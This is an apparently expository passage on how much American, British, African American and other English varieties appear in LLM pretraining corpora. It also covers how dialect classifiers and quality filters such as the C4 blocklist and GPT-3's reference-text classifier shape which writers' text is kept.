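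A word list misses differences in grammar and phrasing, such as *on the weekend* and *at the weekend*. To capture these, Nayeem and Rafiei devised DiAlign, a score based on how often a text's phrases appear in American and British books.

1. The program extracts every run of two to five consecutive words. A text of N words has 4N − 10 of these, so 50 words give 190 overlapping phrases. It discards phrases that contain the name of a person, organisation or place, and phrases made up entirely of very common words such as *of the*.
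2. It looks up each remaining phrase in the American and British sections of Google Books and averages its yearly frequency from 1950 to 2022. It drops any phrase that is absent from either section.
3. It takes the logarithm, to base 2, of the American frequency divided by the British one. The result is positive for a phrase that is commoner in American books and negative for one that is commoner in British books. The program multiplies it by a weight, the difference between the two frequencies divided by their sum, so that phrases with similar frequencies count for little. If the phrase contains a form from the list of pairs, the weight rises by half.
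4. It adds up the American evidence and the British evidence separately and divides each by their total. The two scores sum to 1, and the higher one decides the label.

Suppose that only two phrases remain after filtering: one containing *color*, which is eight times as frequent in American books, and *at the weekend*, which is four times as frequent in British books. For the first, the logarithm of the frequency ratio is 3 and the weight is 7/9 × 1.5, which gives 3.5 points of American evidence. For the second, the logarithm is −2 and the weight is 3/5, which gives 1.2 points of British evidence. The American score is 3.5/4.7, or about 0.74, so DiAlign labels the text American.

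Nayeem and Rafiei tested DiAlign on 1,500 short news passages, half from HuffPost's coverage of the United States and half from the BBC's coverage of England. DiAlign labelled 93.18 per cent correctly. Based on their reported precision and recall, it mistook about 10 per cent of the BBC passages for American and 4 per cent of the HuffPost passages for British. These errors roughly cancel out when three-quarters of the texts are American, so correcting for them would barely change the results for web corpora if the error rates are similar there.

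That condition may not hold, because many web pages, unlike news, are unedited. The test labels were also based on the outlet rather than the writer. DiAlign may partly detect topic too, since a phrase such as *county council* could be more common in British books because of British institutions. Its agreement with the simpler counts is therefore reassuring, but it does not show that the score measures dialect precisely.

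The table gives the American share in six pretraining corpora. The first two columns of figures come from the paired forms. The last column gives the share of documents that DiAlign labelled American in a sample of 10,000 from each corpus.

| Corpus | Main content | Spelling | Vocabulary | DiAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | unpublished novels | 86.8% | 75.0% | 79.9% |
| Wikipedia | encyclopedia articles | 72.9% | 61.4% | 72.2% |
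| C4 | web pages | 75.1% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | web pages | 77.3% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| RedPajama (sample) | mixed | 76.0% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
| Dolma (sample) | mixed | 77.3% | 67.8% | 75.1% |

C4's spelling share happens to match the invented figure of 75 per cent American text in the earlier "color" example.

The same word list gives similar results for post-training data. Across 21 public datasets, Nayeem and Rafiei found 28.9 million occurrences of the paired forms, of which 76.17 per cent were American. The American share ranged from 65.29 per cent in Databricks Dolly 15k, a set of instructions and answers, to 89.72 per cent in WizardLM Evol-Instruct v2, which a language model helped to write. Three large collections, OpenOrca, Super-NaturalInstructions and FLAN, supply about 60 per cent of the occurrences and have shares below 73 per cent. The combined share in the other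 18 datasets is about 83 per cent.

These totals include some ambiguous pairs. Some British publishers, including Oxford University Press, prefer *organize*, but the list counts this spelling as American, and pairs of this type make up nearly 12 per cent of the list. A British programmer who writes *program* also adds to the American total, while an American who uses *lift* as a verb adds to the British one. Nayeem and Rafiei removed the pair *mail* and *post* from one dataset because *post* often meant an online message there. This ambiguity may help explain why vocabulary leans less strongly towards American English than spelling does.

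### What share would be fair?

Nayeem and Rafiei call American English "overrepresented" and test each pretraining corpus against an even split between American and British English. An even split is an odd standard because the United States has about 330 million people and the United Kingdom about 67 million. The table compares it with alternatives based on these populations and on the website counts from Lucy and colleagues.

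| Basis of comparison | Expected American share |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for the two varieties | 50% |
| Populations of the United States and the United Kingdom | 83% |
| Websites in the United States and the United Kingdom | 79% |
| Websites in the United States and nine countries that mostly follow British conventions | 64% |

The nine countries are the United Kingdom, India, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa, Ireland, Malaysia, Singapore and Nigeria. With 75 per cent American spelling, C4 contains too much American English by the first and last standards and too little by the other two. Counting people instead of websites would lower the last figure further. If India, Pakistan and Nigeria had 200 million users of English between them (an illustrative figure), Americans would make up about 55 per cent of the combined population.

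The audit measures the corpora's skew well enough, but whether that skew is excessive depends on which population the corpora are supposed to represent. The roughly three-to-one ratio is what matters for predicting a model's default, whether or not it is fair.

### Indian, Nigerian and Singaporean English

Nayeem and Rafiei chose British English as their reference partly because colonial rule had established its conventions in schools, courts and newspapers across much of the world. Many varieties therefore share British spelling, and the comparison counts an Indian, Nigerian or Singaporean writer who uses *colour* as British. It also leaves out *prepone*, an Indian English verb for moving something to an earlier time. Writers of AAL mostly use American spelling, so the comparison doesn't distinguish them from other American writers either.

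Other word lists could detect some of these varieties. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) lists 108 markers drawn from sociolinguistic research, including words, grammatical constructions and conversational habits. Of these, 52 are for Indian English, 32 for Singaporean and 24 for Nigerian. The markers are sparse, with 624 instances in 1,490 emails, posts and news articles, so a count would need a lot of text. It would also miss writers who use standard forms.

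Nayeem and Rafiei suggest extending DiAlign to other pairs of varieties, for example by building an Indian reference corpus from newspapers, institutions and other sites of known origin. But the existing reference corpora are too small. *DiaLLM* (2026) reports that the International Corpus of English, a family of comparable national corpora, has 1.6 million tokens of usable text for India, 1.4 million for Singapore and 1.3 million for Nigeria. Most five-word phrases will not occur in a corpus that small. Researchers could collect much more text from the web, but then they would be judging convenience samples against another convenience sample. In *Modeling Global Syntactic Variation in English Using Dialect Classification* (2019), an earlier study of national varieties, Jonathan Dunn warned that African and East Asian varieties might be missing because Common Crawl and Twitter contain too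 little of them.

In *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) measured how well two families of models, Meta's OPT and the multilingual BLOOM, predicted English tweets from 927 places. They used perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text badly. To keep topics similar, they grouped the tweets into sets that each contained one tweet for every word on a list of 250 common words, such as *money* and *school*. This gave 86,186 sets from 130 countries.

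The table gives each country's average in standard deviations from the overall mean. Negative figures mean that the model predicted the tweets better than average.

| Country | OPT (2.7 billion parameters) | BLOOM (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Pakistan | 0.11 | 0.90 |
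| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| Malaysia | 1.38 | 1.16 |

Filipino writers generally follow American spelling conventions, so a two-way count of spellings would treat much of their English as American, yet both models predict their tweets badly. Results also varied within countries, far more among the 54 Indian locations than among the 26 British ones.

Dunn and colleagues think the pattern indicates where the training data came from, since the two model families have similar designs and share most of the skew despite different corpora. This inference is indirect, because high perplexity can reflect unfamiliar place names as well as unfamiliar grammar, and tweets from multilingual countries may mix languages even after filtering. The number of pages from a country is also a weak predictor of perplexity. India has far more pages in C4 than Nigeria or Pakistan, but the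 models predict its tweets worse. Neither population nor income per head explained the differences between countries, and the volume of air travel did not explain those between places. Both model families are also old and small by current standards, so the results are better evidence about the corpora of their time than about present models.

### Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese

Corpora in other languages have the same problem, but the audits compare regions, not dialects. Al Ghussin and colleagues sorted documents by topic and measured how much the topic distributions differed between regions that share a language, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Arabic documents from Egypt and Morocco were 0.079 apart, slightly more than English documents from India and the United States at 0.071. The Spanish and Portuguese pairs they singled out were 0.035 and 0.028 apart. All four distances are much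 larger than those between random halves of the same region's documents, which were usually below 0.002.

The comparison shows that "Arabic" or "Spanish" text covers different subjects depending on its region, although the topic categories are rough. When two people agreed on a category, the program chose the same one only 22 per cent of the time. The comparison also cannot show which variety the documents use. A corpus could contain plenty of text from Egypt but very little Egyptian Arabic, because newspapers in Cairo, like those in Casablanca, publish mainly in Modern Standard Arabic, which differs considerably from the Arabic that people speak in either city.

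Estimates of South America's share of the data vary with the material studied. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 audit of text, speech and video datasets by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in which South American data made up less than 0.2 per cent on average. Brazil accounts for 1.3 per cent of the words in Dunn and Adams's web corpus, which excludes .com addresses, and 2.8 per cent of the world's people. The rest of South America accounts for 7.0 per cent of the words and 2.9 per cent of the people. Neither source separates Brazilian from European Portuguese within a training corpus, so the balance between the two standards remains unknown.

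## How much African American Language do web corpora contain, and who wrote it?

Spelling counts cannot show how much African American Language (AAL) a corpus contains. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) reports AAL in less than 0.2 per cent of documents in each of 12 open pretraining corpora. These figures come from a classifier that an earlier team trained on tweets. Its scores measure something narrower than whether a text is in AAL, which affects every count.

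### How the classifier scores a text

No large collection of text labelled as AAL existed, so Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, used neighbourhood demographics instead. They took 59.2 million geotagged tweets that 2.8 million people in the United States had sent in 2013. They matched each tweet to its census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents, and noted the percentages who were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. They averaged these percentages over each user's tweets to get a rough guide to the user's background and surroundings.

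They then fitted a model with four word distributions, one per group, over a vocabulary of 191,873 words. The model assumes that each word of a tweet comes from one of the four distributions. The proportions tend to resemble the demographics of the user's neighbourhood but can vary from tweet to tweet, so someone in a mostly Black neighbourhood who tweets in standard English can get a low AAL score.

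A web page comes without a location, so only its words count. The program estimates the probability qₜ that word t came from the distribution associated with African American neighbourhoods, and averages over all T words:

score = (1/T) Σₜ qₜ.

A score of 0.6 means that the model attributes about 60 per cent of the words to that distribution. It does not mean there is a 60 per cent chance that the writer is Black, or that an AAL speaker would recognise the text as AAL. The model ignores word order. "I be in my office at 7.30" is AAL because of its grammar, but its words are all ordinary, so they give the classifier little evidence of AAL.

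The surrounding text also affects how the program classifies each word. The program multiplies a word's frequency in a distribution by the number of other words already assigned to that distribution, plus a constant of 1/16. If nine other words are all assigned to the white-aligned distribution, the multipliers are 9 + 1/16 for that distribution and 1/16 for the AAL distribution. A tenth word must then be 145 times as frequent in the AAL distribution as in the white-aligned one to have an even chance of counting as AAL. *Iont*, a spelling of "I don't", is 931 times as frequent in the AAL distribution as elsewhere, so it would exceed this threshold. With 999 other words assigned to the white-aligned distribution, the threshold rises to about 16,000, and *iont* would fall below it.

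Blodgett and colleagues could not check enough tweets by hand, so they tested whether known features of AAL appeared where expected. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAL pronunciation, 30 were at least as frequent in the AAL distribution as elsewhere. The exception was *brotha*, which other Americans have adopted. Three constructions, including the habitual *be* and the *done* of "I done laughed", were roughly 9 to 14 times as common among users with high AAL scores as among white-aligned users. These constructions became more frequent up to scores of 0.7 to 0.8 and then declined, which Blodgett and colleagues suggest is because the highest-scoring tweets were shorter.

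### Counts in 12 corpora

Deas and colleagues scored every document in eight corpora and a 250-gigabyte sample of each of four larger ones. They counted a document as AAL if its AAL score was higher than its scores for white-aligned, Hispanic-aligned and other English.

| Corpus | Documents searched | Counted as AAL | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 15,907 | 0.0009% |
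| RedPajama | 968 million | 63,189 | 0.007% |
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 858 | 0.01% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 105 million (sample) | 11,673 | 0.01% |
| Olmo-mix | 238 million (sample) | 317,178 | 0.02% |
| FineWeb | 38 million (sample) | 10,470 | 0.03% |
| Dolmino-mix | 165 million | 53,937 | 0.03% |
| C4 | 365 million | 280,604 | 0.07% |
| The Pile | 140 million | 109,333 | 0.08% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 1,143,244 | 0.12% |
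| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 176 million (sample) | 684,099 | 0.18% |

FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that a filter rates as educational, and Deas and colleagues included it as a low baseline. RedPajama-v2, which has the highest share, is a lightly filtered pool that developers are meant to select from themselves.

For two of the sampled corpora, the published shares do not match the counts. In RedPajama-v2, 684,099 out of 176 million is 0.39 per cent, but the published share is 0.18 per cent, plus or minus 0.09 points. The Olmo-mix counts give 0.13 per cent, but the published share is 0.02 per cent. The shares for the other ten corpora are consistent with their counts.

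The 12 results are also not fully independent. Dolma includes C4, for example, and 17 per cent of all the AAL documents appear in more than one corpus. Dodge and colleagues had already reported in 2021 that C4 was 0.07 per cent AAL and 97.8 per cent white-aligned English. They measured dialect because they considered it neither feasible nor ethical to guess who wrote each page. They used the same classifier, so the matching figures confirm the counting but not the classifier's accuracy.

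### Do the counted documents contain AAL?

Deas and colleagues asked three annotators to read 1,054 of the texts the classifier had picked out. All three described themselves as native AAL speakers and had studied linguistics or computational linguistics. Three-quarters of the texts came from C4, and the rest came from pages that C4's list of forbidden words had removed. The annotators were to accept a text if any part of it contained AAL features or terms, whether or not they sounded natural.

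Even by this generous standard they rejected more than half the texts in every score band.

| AAL score | Documents in C4 | Texts with AAL features, according to annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

Texts with higher scores were less likely to contain AAL. The share fell from 44.7 per cent in the lowest band to 23.0 per cent in the highest. Each of these two bands held about a tenth of the sample, or some 105 texts, so each percentage is uncertain by 8 to 10 points, but the fall is too large to be due to chance in sampling.

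Deas and colleagues think the classifier reacts to individual words that resemble AAL vocabulary. A RedPajama page listing popular performers, including Wiz Khalifa, Lil Wayne and Lil Baby, scored 0.80. Strings of search terms also score high. Connected prose in any dialect contains many words that all Americans use, which lower its score, whereas a list of rappers contains hardly any. That would explain why the classifier does worst in the top band.

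Some of the classifier's errors are unrelated to Black culture. *Towards a Deep Multi-layered Dialectal Language Analysis* (2022) points out that a message gets no score if none of its words are in the classifier's vocabulary. A computer file, however, may contain just enough recognisable tokens to get one. A file header made up largely of hash marks scored 0.80. The annotators also found other varieties of English among the texts, including a passage in Hawai'i Creole. One C4 example that Deas and colleagues print as hip-hop lyrics includes the line "Catch am, catch am!" and appears to be in Nigerian Pidgin, where *am* means "him" or "it".

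These false positives make the published share too high. Applying the annotators' percentages to the C4 documents in each band gives about 25,300 documents with AAL features, or 0.007 per cent of the corpus. But the five bands contain only 60,204 of the 280,604 documents that Deas and colleagues counted. In the other 220,400, AAL had the highest of the four scores but still scored below 0.5, and the annotators judged none of these documents. The share for C4 is 0.03 per cent if 42 per cent of them contain AAL, as in the five bands, and just under 0.07 per cent if all of them do.

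The share is too low because the classifier misses some passages of AAL. A news report that quotes an AAL speaker for two sentences counts as white-aligned, as does a page with AAL grammar and standard spelling. The number of such pages is unknown because the annotators read only texts that the classifier had selected, but it could easily be large. If one in a thousand of the rejected C4 documents contained a passage of AAL, the classifier would have missed about 365,000 documents, more than the entire published count. AAL speakers could read a random sample of the rejected documents to estimate the number, but at that rate they would have to read about a thousand documents to find one with AAL.

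The published share could therefore be higher or lower than the true share of documents that contain some AAL. But the classifier should rarely miss documents written mainly in AAL with non-standard spelling, so these must be very scarce in all 12 corpora. Deas and colleagues could not examine the training corpora of closed models such as GPT-4o because the developers have not released them.

Researchers still depend on the 2013 tweets. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) builds a test set of 17,479 examples from them. It describes one tweet as recognisably AAL, although the tweet's most obvious marker is "wanna", which Americans of all backgrounds use. Three native speakers did check 2,000 of the examples, and all three agreed on whether the original tweet sounded natural in 87.0 per cent of cases.

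### Lyrics, advertisements and imitations

Not all text with AAL features comes from AAL speakers, and some of it comes from performances such as songs. Deas and colleagues looked for lyrics by checking whether each document counted as AAL shared any run of eight tokens with a large lyrics collection, ignoring capitals and punctuation. About 12 per cent of C4's AAL documents did, as did nearly 15 per cent of those in the version of C4 without the word list. When a match required 13 tokens, the share ranged from roughly 2 to 50 per cent across the corpora.

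Deas and colleagues regard these figures as minimums, since the collection lacks some songs and a spelling such as *goin* for *going* can hide a match. That is right for lyrics copied in full, but eight tokens can be as few as five or six words, and an everyday phrase of that length may appear in a song by chance. They do not report how often white-aligned documents match the same lyrics, a comparison that would show how many matches are coincidences.

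Lyrics are also a different problem from false positives, because many rappers speak AAL and their lyrics are AAL in a particular register. A model that learned AAL largely from rap would learn mostly that register. Deas and colleagues object that lyrics do not represent how people ordinarily talk, and that the training data does not label which texts are songs.

Of the C4 texts in which the annotators found AAL features, they thought 51 per cent were unlikely to be by a native AAL speaker. They thought 70 per cent of those had no human author, a category whose examples in the instructions included advertisements as well as language models. About 36 per cent of the AAL texts therefore seemed non-human, 15 per cent seemed to be human imitations and 49 per cent were plausibly authentic. C4 dates from April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, so most of the seemingly non-human texts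 are probably spam and automatically assembled pages.

The imitations include posts on forums and from corporate social media accounts. One advertisement includes the phrase "Ball out by clicking the link below". A review of a rap album, which scored 0.91, appears to be a parody full of misspellings. Such texts tend to exaggerate AAL features, so the classifier finds them more easily, but they are worse evidence of how AAL speakers write.

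Judging authorship from the text alone is difficult. In an earlier study, which Deas and colleagues cite for comparison, annotators judged 21 per cent of AAL texts by real people to be unnatural or non-human. Some of the 51 per cent may therefore be genuine. If the judgements are taken at face value, about 12,400 C4 documents with a score above 0.5 contain AAL and could be by a native speaker, or one in 29,000 documents in the corpus.

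Deas and colleagues tried to trace the AAL texts to their websites, but only 5 per cent came from sites on a list of about 99,000 popular ones. Most of these were entertainment sites, and the next most common category includes social media and technical forums. The sources of the other 95 per cent remain largely unknown.

### Stereotypes and appropriateness

The annotators also rated, on four-point scales, whether each text could reinforce stereotypes of AAL or its speakers and whether it would ever be appropriate for a language model to produce it. They considered 24.5 per cent of C4's AAL texts stereotypical and 28.9 per cent inappropriate. In the version of C4 without the word list, the figures were 40.7 and 48.1 per cent.

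These percentages are much weaker evidence than the judgements about dialect. Deas and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the proportion of texts on which two annotators agreed and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. With the four points reduced to yes or no, kappa was 0.747 for the presence of AAL features and 0.619 for native authorship, but only 0.188 for appropriateness and −0.021 for stereotypes. Two annotators were no more likely to pick the same texts as stereotypical than if they had chosen at random.

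Deas and colleagues expected disagreement, because they wanted personal reactions and so gave no detailed definitions. The calculation also used only 41 shared texts. Still, "24.5 per cent" is an average of three people's reactions rather than a fixed set of harmful documents, and three other people could easily produce a different figure.

The appropriateness rating has another weakness as a guide to training data. To recognise abuse, a model may need to train on text that it should not produce, as Goldberg argued. Deas and colleagues assume that such text is unsuitable for training.

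### Is population share a fair yardstick?

Deas and colleagues call AAL underrepresented because about 80 per cent of African Americans, or about 10 per cent of all Americans, speak it. AAL's share of documents, 0.07 per cent, is less than a hundredth of its speakers' share of the population.

But one percentage counts people who ever use AAL, while the other counts documents written mostly in it. AAL speakers also use standard English, and many would choose it for a company website or a job application. A corpus could therefore represent African American writers proportionally and still contain very little AAL. For example, *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) puts African Americans' share at 6 per cent for news articles and 0.05 per cent for Wikipedia, presumably counting the writers, but news outlets publish almost entirely in standard English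 whoever the reporter is. The comparison also assumes an American corpus, but only about half of C4's pages are on American servers. Allowing for that would halve the expected share to about 5 per cent.

Written sources contain so little of dialects like AAL because these have traditionally existed mainly in speech, Blodgett and colleagues note. Casual writing, such as tweets, is a closer comparison. Of the 59.2 million tweets Blodgett and colleagues collected, 830,000, or 1.4 per cent, came from users whose words the model attributed overwhelmingly to the AAL distribution. This strict criterion leaves out people who use AAL only occasionally, but African Americans were overrepresented on Twitter in its early years, according to *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017). The 1.4 per cent figure is a rough benchmark for informal American writing, and is about twenty times C4's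 published share.

The right benchmark for AAL's share of a corpus depends on what the corpus is for. If it is meant to represent published prose, a tiny share may be accurate, because publishers and schools have long kept the variety out of print. If it is meant to prepare a model for people who type as they talk, the tweets are a better benchmark, and by that measure AAL is underrepresented, though by far less than the population figures suggest.

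Recordings would be even closer to everyday AAL. The main public source is the Corpus of Regional African American Language, which Dunlap and McCoy (2026) describe in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* as 272 transcribed interviews with native speakers born between 1890 and 2005. Most of the 16 automated filters that Deas and colleagues tested would be more likely to keep transcripts like these than AAL tweets or lyrics, but few such transcripts exist on the web.

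## Whose writing do quality filters remove?

Before a model trains on web text, developers discard most of what the crawler collected. Google's team started C4 with 1.1 billion pages that a program had identified as English, and kept 365 million. Newer filters can be stricter. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied the filters of two corpora to a sample of Common Crawl in all languages. RefinedWeb's filters kept 13 per cent of the tokens, and DCLM-Baseline's kept 2.1 per cent.

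Much of the text that quality filters discard is spam or clutter. But every filter applies some test of what good text looks like, so the corpus also excludes people whose writing fails that test.

### Simple rules and the C4 blocklist

Some filters are only a few lines of code. C4's rules delete every line that lacks closing punctuation or has fewer than three words, and then every page with fewer than five sentences. This removes menus and buttons, but also verse, lyrics and chat messages written without full stops.

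Another common rule requires a page to contain at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight: *the*, *be*, *to*, *of*, *and*, *that*, *have* and *with*. Nearly all English prose in standard spelling passes. The Hawai'i Creole lines that Deas and colleagues print from C4 would fail on their own, because the writer spells *and*, *that* and *the* as *an*, *dat* and *da*, and uses none of the other five words.

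C4's blocklist removes any page that contains a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list's compilers wanted to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions, and C4's developers reused it to exclude offensive pages. Dodge and colleagues published a version of C4 without this step, so the filter's effect can be measured. It removed about 30 million pages, which made up 7.6 per cent of all pages but contained 21 per cent of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, because a long page has more chances to include a listed word.

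Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Mentions of sexual orientations were more strongly associated with removal than mentions of any other identity the researchers searched for. They read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22 per cent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 per cent of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

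They also scored the pages with the tweet-trained dialect classifier. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of the pages classified as AAL and 32 per cent of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those classified as white-aligned English. The later counts by Deas and colleagues imply a rate of 37 per cent for AAL.

Part of this gap probably exists because the blocklist and the dialect classifier respond to the same words. The list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and a page containing it is more likely both to be classified as AAL and to be removed. An AAL sentence such as "I be in my office at 7.30" contains nothing on the list. But when Deas and colleagues used a separate program to detect 17 grammatical constructions of AAL, all were rarer in the version of C4 filtered with the blocklist. Omitting a form of "be", as in "he running",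 was the most frequent construction before the blocklist was applied but ranked much lower after it.

### Is the page in English?

Most English corpora include only pages that a language identifier scores as English. The identifier is a small classifier trained on labelled samples to recognise the words and letter sequences typical of each language. It gives each page a probability of being English, and developers choose the minimum for keeping a page. The minimum was 0.65 for RefinedWeb and 0.99 for C4, which used a different identifier.

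A threshold also limits how much of another language an English page may contain. Lucy and colleagues tested four language identifiers on websites they had linked to countries. With one identifier, filtering out the lowest-scoring pages removed a share of East Asian pages 2.4 times as large as the share of Northern European pages. They found that some paragraphs scored as non-English were in English but full of foreign names of people, places or products. Others were in another language because the writer had switched languages or added a translation.

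All four identifiers still gave Asian pages the lowest scores after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for topic and length. They had already dropped every page with a score below 0.5 when they built the dataset, so their figures understate the true loss.

### Resemblance to reference text

OpenAI filtered the web pages for GPT-3 with a classifier that compared each page with text the developers considered good. OpenAI did not release the classifier, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They trained their version to tell two groups of text apart. One group contained 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books and a public imitation of GPT-2's training set of pages linked from Reddit. The other contained 240 million words from random Common Crawl pages.

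The classifier assigns a weight wⱼ to each feature j, which is a word or short phrase, and computes

score = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ.

Here xⱼ measures how much of feature j the page contains, and b is a constant. The score is the estimated probability that the page came from the reference texts rather than the general web. Features that are more common in the reference texts tend to get positive weights, and features that are more common on the general web tend to get negative ones. Adding 0.7 to z doubles the odds, which raises a score of 50 per cent to 67, and subtracting 0.7 lowers it to 33. The calculation does not measure whether a page is true, clear or well written. A dialect that is less common in Wikipedia, books and popular news than on the web as a whole will usually lower a page's score.

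Some developers set a cut-off, while GPT-3's sampled pages according to their scores, so that a low-scoring page still had some chance of inclusion.

A perplexity filter needs only the reference text. Developers train a simple model on Wikipedia that predicts each word from the four before it, and calculate

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | xₜ₋₄ … xₜ₋₁)),

where T is the number of words. If every word had a probability of 1 in 200, the perplexity would be 200. Developers then keep, for example, the third of pages with the lowest perplexity. Wikipedia's editors rarely write "I am in my office" and almost never "I be in my office", so a page with the first phrase starts at a disadvantage and a page with the second at a greater one.

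The filter for FineWeb-Edu uses a language model's ratings instead of a reference text. Its developers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta chat model, score sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to predict those scores across the whole corpus. Ordinary conversation has little educational value in this sense, so it scores low in any dialect, and varieties that people use mainly in conversation lose the largest share of their text.

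### School newspapers and GPT-3's filter

To find out whose writing the rebuilt GPT-3 filter would keep, Gururangan and colleagues needed many texts of one kind from places with known demographics. They collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 American high school newspapers published between 2010 and 2019. They averaged the filter's scores for each newspaper and, for 968 schools with enough records, compared the averages with census and school data.

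Schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas had higher scores. These traits tend to occur together, so a regression separated their influences. The table applies the regression coefficients to some large but plausible differences between two schools.

| Difference between the schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Entirely urban county, not entirely rural | 6.9 points |
| 60% of local adults have degrees, not 20% | 2.4 points |
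| Local homes are worth four times as much | 2.0 points |
| Four times as many pupils | 1.2 points |

A school with all four advantages would score 12.5 points higher on a scale of 100. But the regression explains only 14 per cent of the variation between schools, so a newspaper's location predicts its score poorly.

Subject matter has larger effects. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, Gururangan and colleagues found that articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. The regression on schools did not adjust for topic, so rural pupils may score lower because of their topics rather than how they write. The study also measured neighbourhoods rather than individual writers, and did not measure dialect. The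 results show that the filter would remove more writing from some places, but not which features of the writing are responsible.

The scores also had little to do with other standards of quality. News outlets with poor records for accuracy scored as well as reliable ones. In 12,100 essays from an English proficiency test, the correlation between the filter's score and the examiners' marks was only 0.12. The filter's score depended far more on the essay question, and essays about advertising scored 67 points above the baseline. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than both prize-winning non-fiction and a collection of self-published novels.

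### Whose websites ten filters drop

Lucy and colleagues could examine the writers more directly because they had each website's "about" page. They ran ten filters on one other page, chosen at random, from each site: the four language identifiers, four classifiers with different reference texts, a Wikipedia perplexity filter and a set of 19 simple rules. For most filters, they checked which pages would remain if developers kept only the top-scoring 10 per cent, and which would be lost if developers removed the bottom 10 per cent. If occupation made no difference, each figure in the table would be 10 per cent.

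| Reference text of the classifier | Most often in the top tenth | Most often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages, as for GPT-3 | correspondents, 38% | home inspectors, 33% |
| Reddit-linked pages | game developers, 43% | home inspectors, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | correspondents, 32% | quilters, 25% |
| Wikipedia | laureates, 35% | wedding planners, 21% |

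The classifiers sort pages by subject. Reddit users link to pages about games and software, Wikipedia's editors cite news reports, and Wikipedia has many articles about prize-winners. Few people write about inspecting houses in any of these places. The Wikipedia classifier also put people who called themselves "momma" or "mama" in its bottom tenth about twice as often as average.

In a regression that included topic, continent and type of owner, topic usually had the strongest effect on the quality classifiers' scores. Writing by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower, while a country's economic output made no significant difference.

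Overall, every filter Lucy and colleagues tested removed a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals'. The 19 rules removed 28.3 per cent of organisations' pages and 25.9 per cent of individuals'. Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse, because organisations can pay editors and filters may penalise colloquial language. Organisations run most online shops, whose pages tend to be short and repetitive. The result counts against the idea that quality filters mainly remove informal personal writing, though people with their own websites, many of them artists and designers, may write more formally than most.

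Filters affect the people a text mentions differently from the people who write it. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) matched names in Common Crawl samples from August 2024 to a database of notable people, and ran seven filters on the text around them. C4's blocklist removed 4.2 per cent of the sentences that mentioned Western women and 2.3 per cent of those that mentioned Western men. A classifier based on Reddit-linked pages removed more sentences about men, at 44.6 per cent compared with 33.1 per cent for women. The paper's conclusion that filtering affects women most holds for the blocklist and some of the toxicity classifiers, but not for the quality classifiers.

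### African American Language in 16 filters

The school newspapers and "about" pages carry no dialect labels, so Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, including language identifiers, toxicity classifiers, reference-text classifiers and language models that grade pages directly. From the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, they took every text with an AAL score of at least 0.8, about 235,000 texts, and an equal number with a white-aligned score of at least 0.8. They put the filters' outputs on a common scale, and 13 of the 16 filters gave the AAL texts a lower average score, which would make those texts more likely to be removed.

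This is weaker evidence about dialect than it appears. The team's annotators found that most C4 texts with scores this high contain no AAL features. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the filters may have given low scores mostly to junk, as their developers intended. The AAL texts were also shorter, averaging 510 in length against 785, and both Gururangan and colleagues and Lucy and colleagues found that short texts usually get lower quality scores.

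Two of the three exceptions are classifiers whose only reference text is Wikipedia. This is surprising, since Wikipedia is written in very standard English, but subject matter may explain it. Among the "about" pages, Lucy and colleagues' Wikipedia classifier put 21 per cent of those on music and bands in its top tenth, about twice the expected share. A page that lists rappers may resemble Wikipedia in subject, whatever its dialect, and the AAL group probably contains many such pages.

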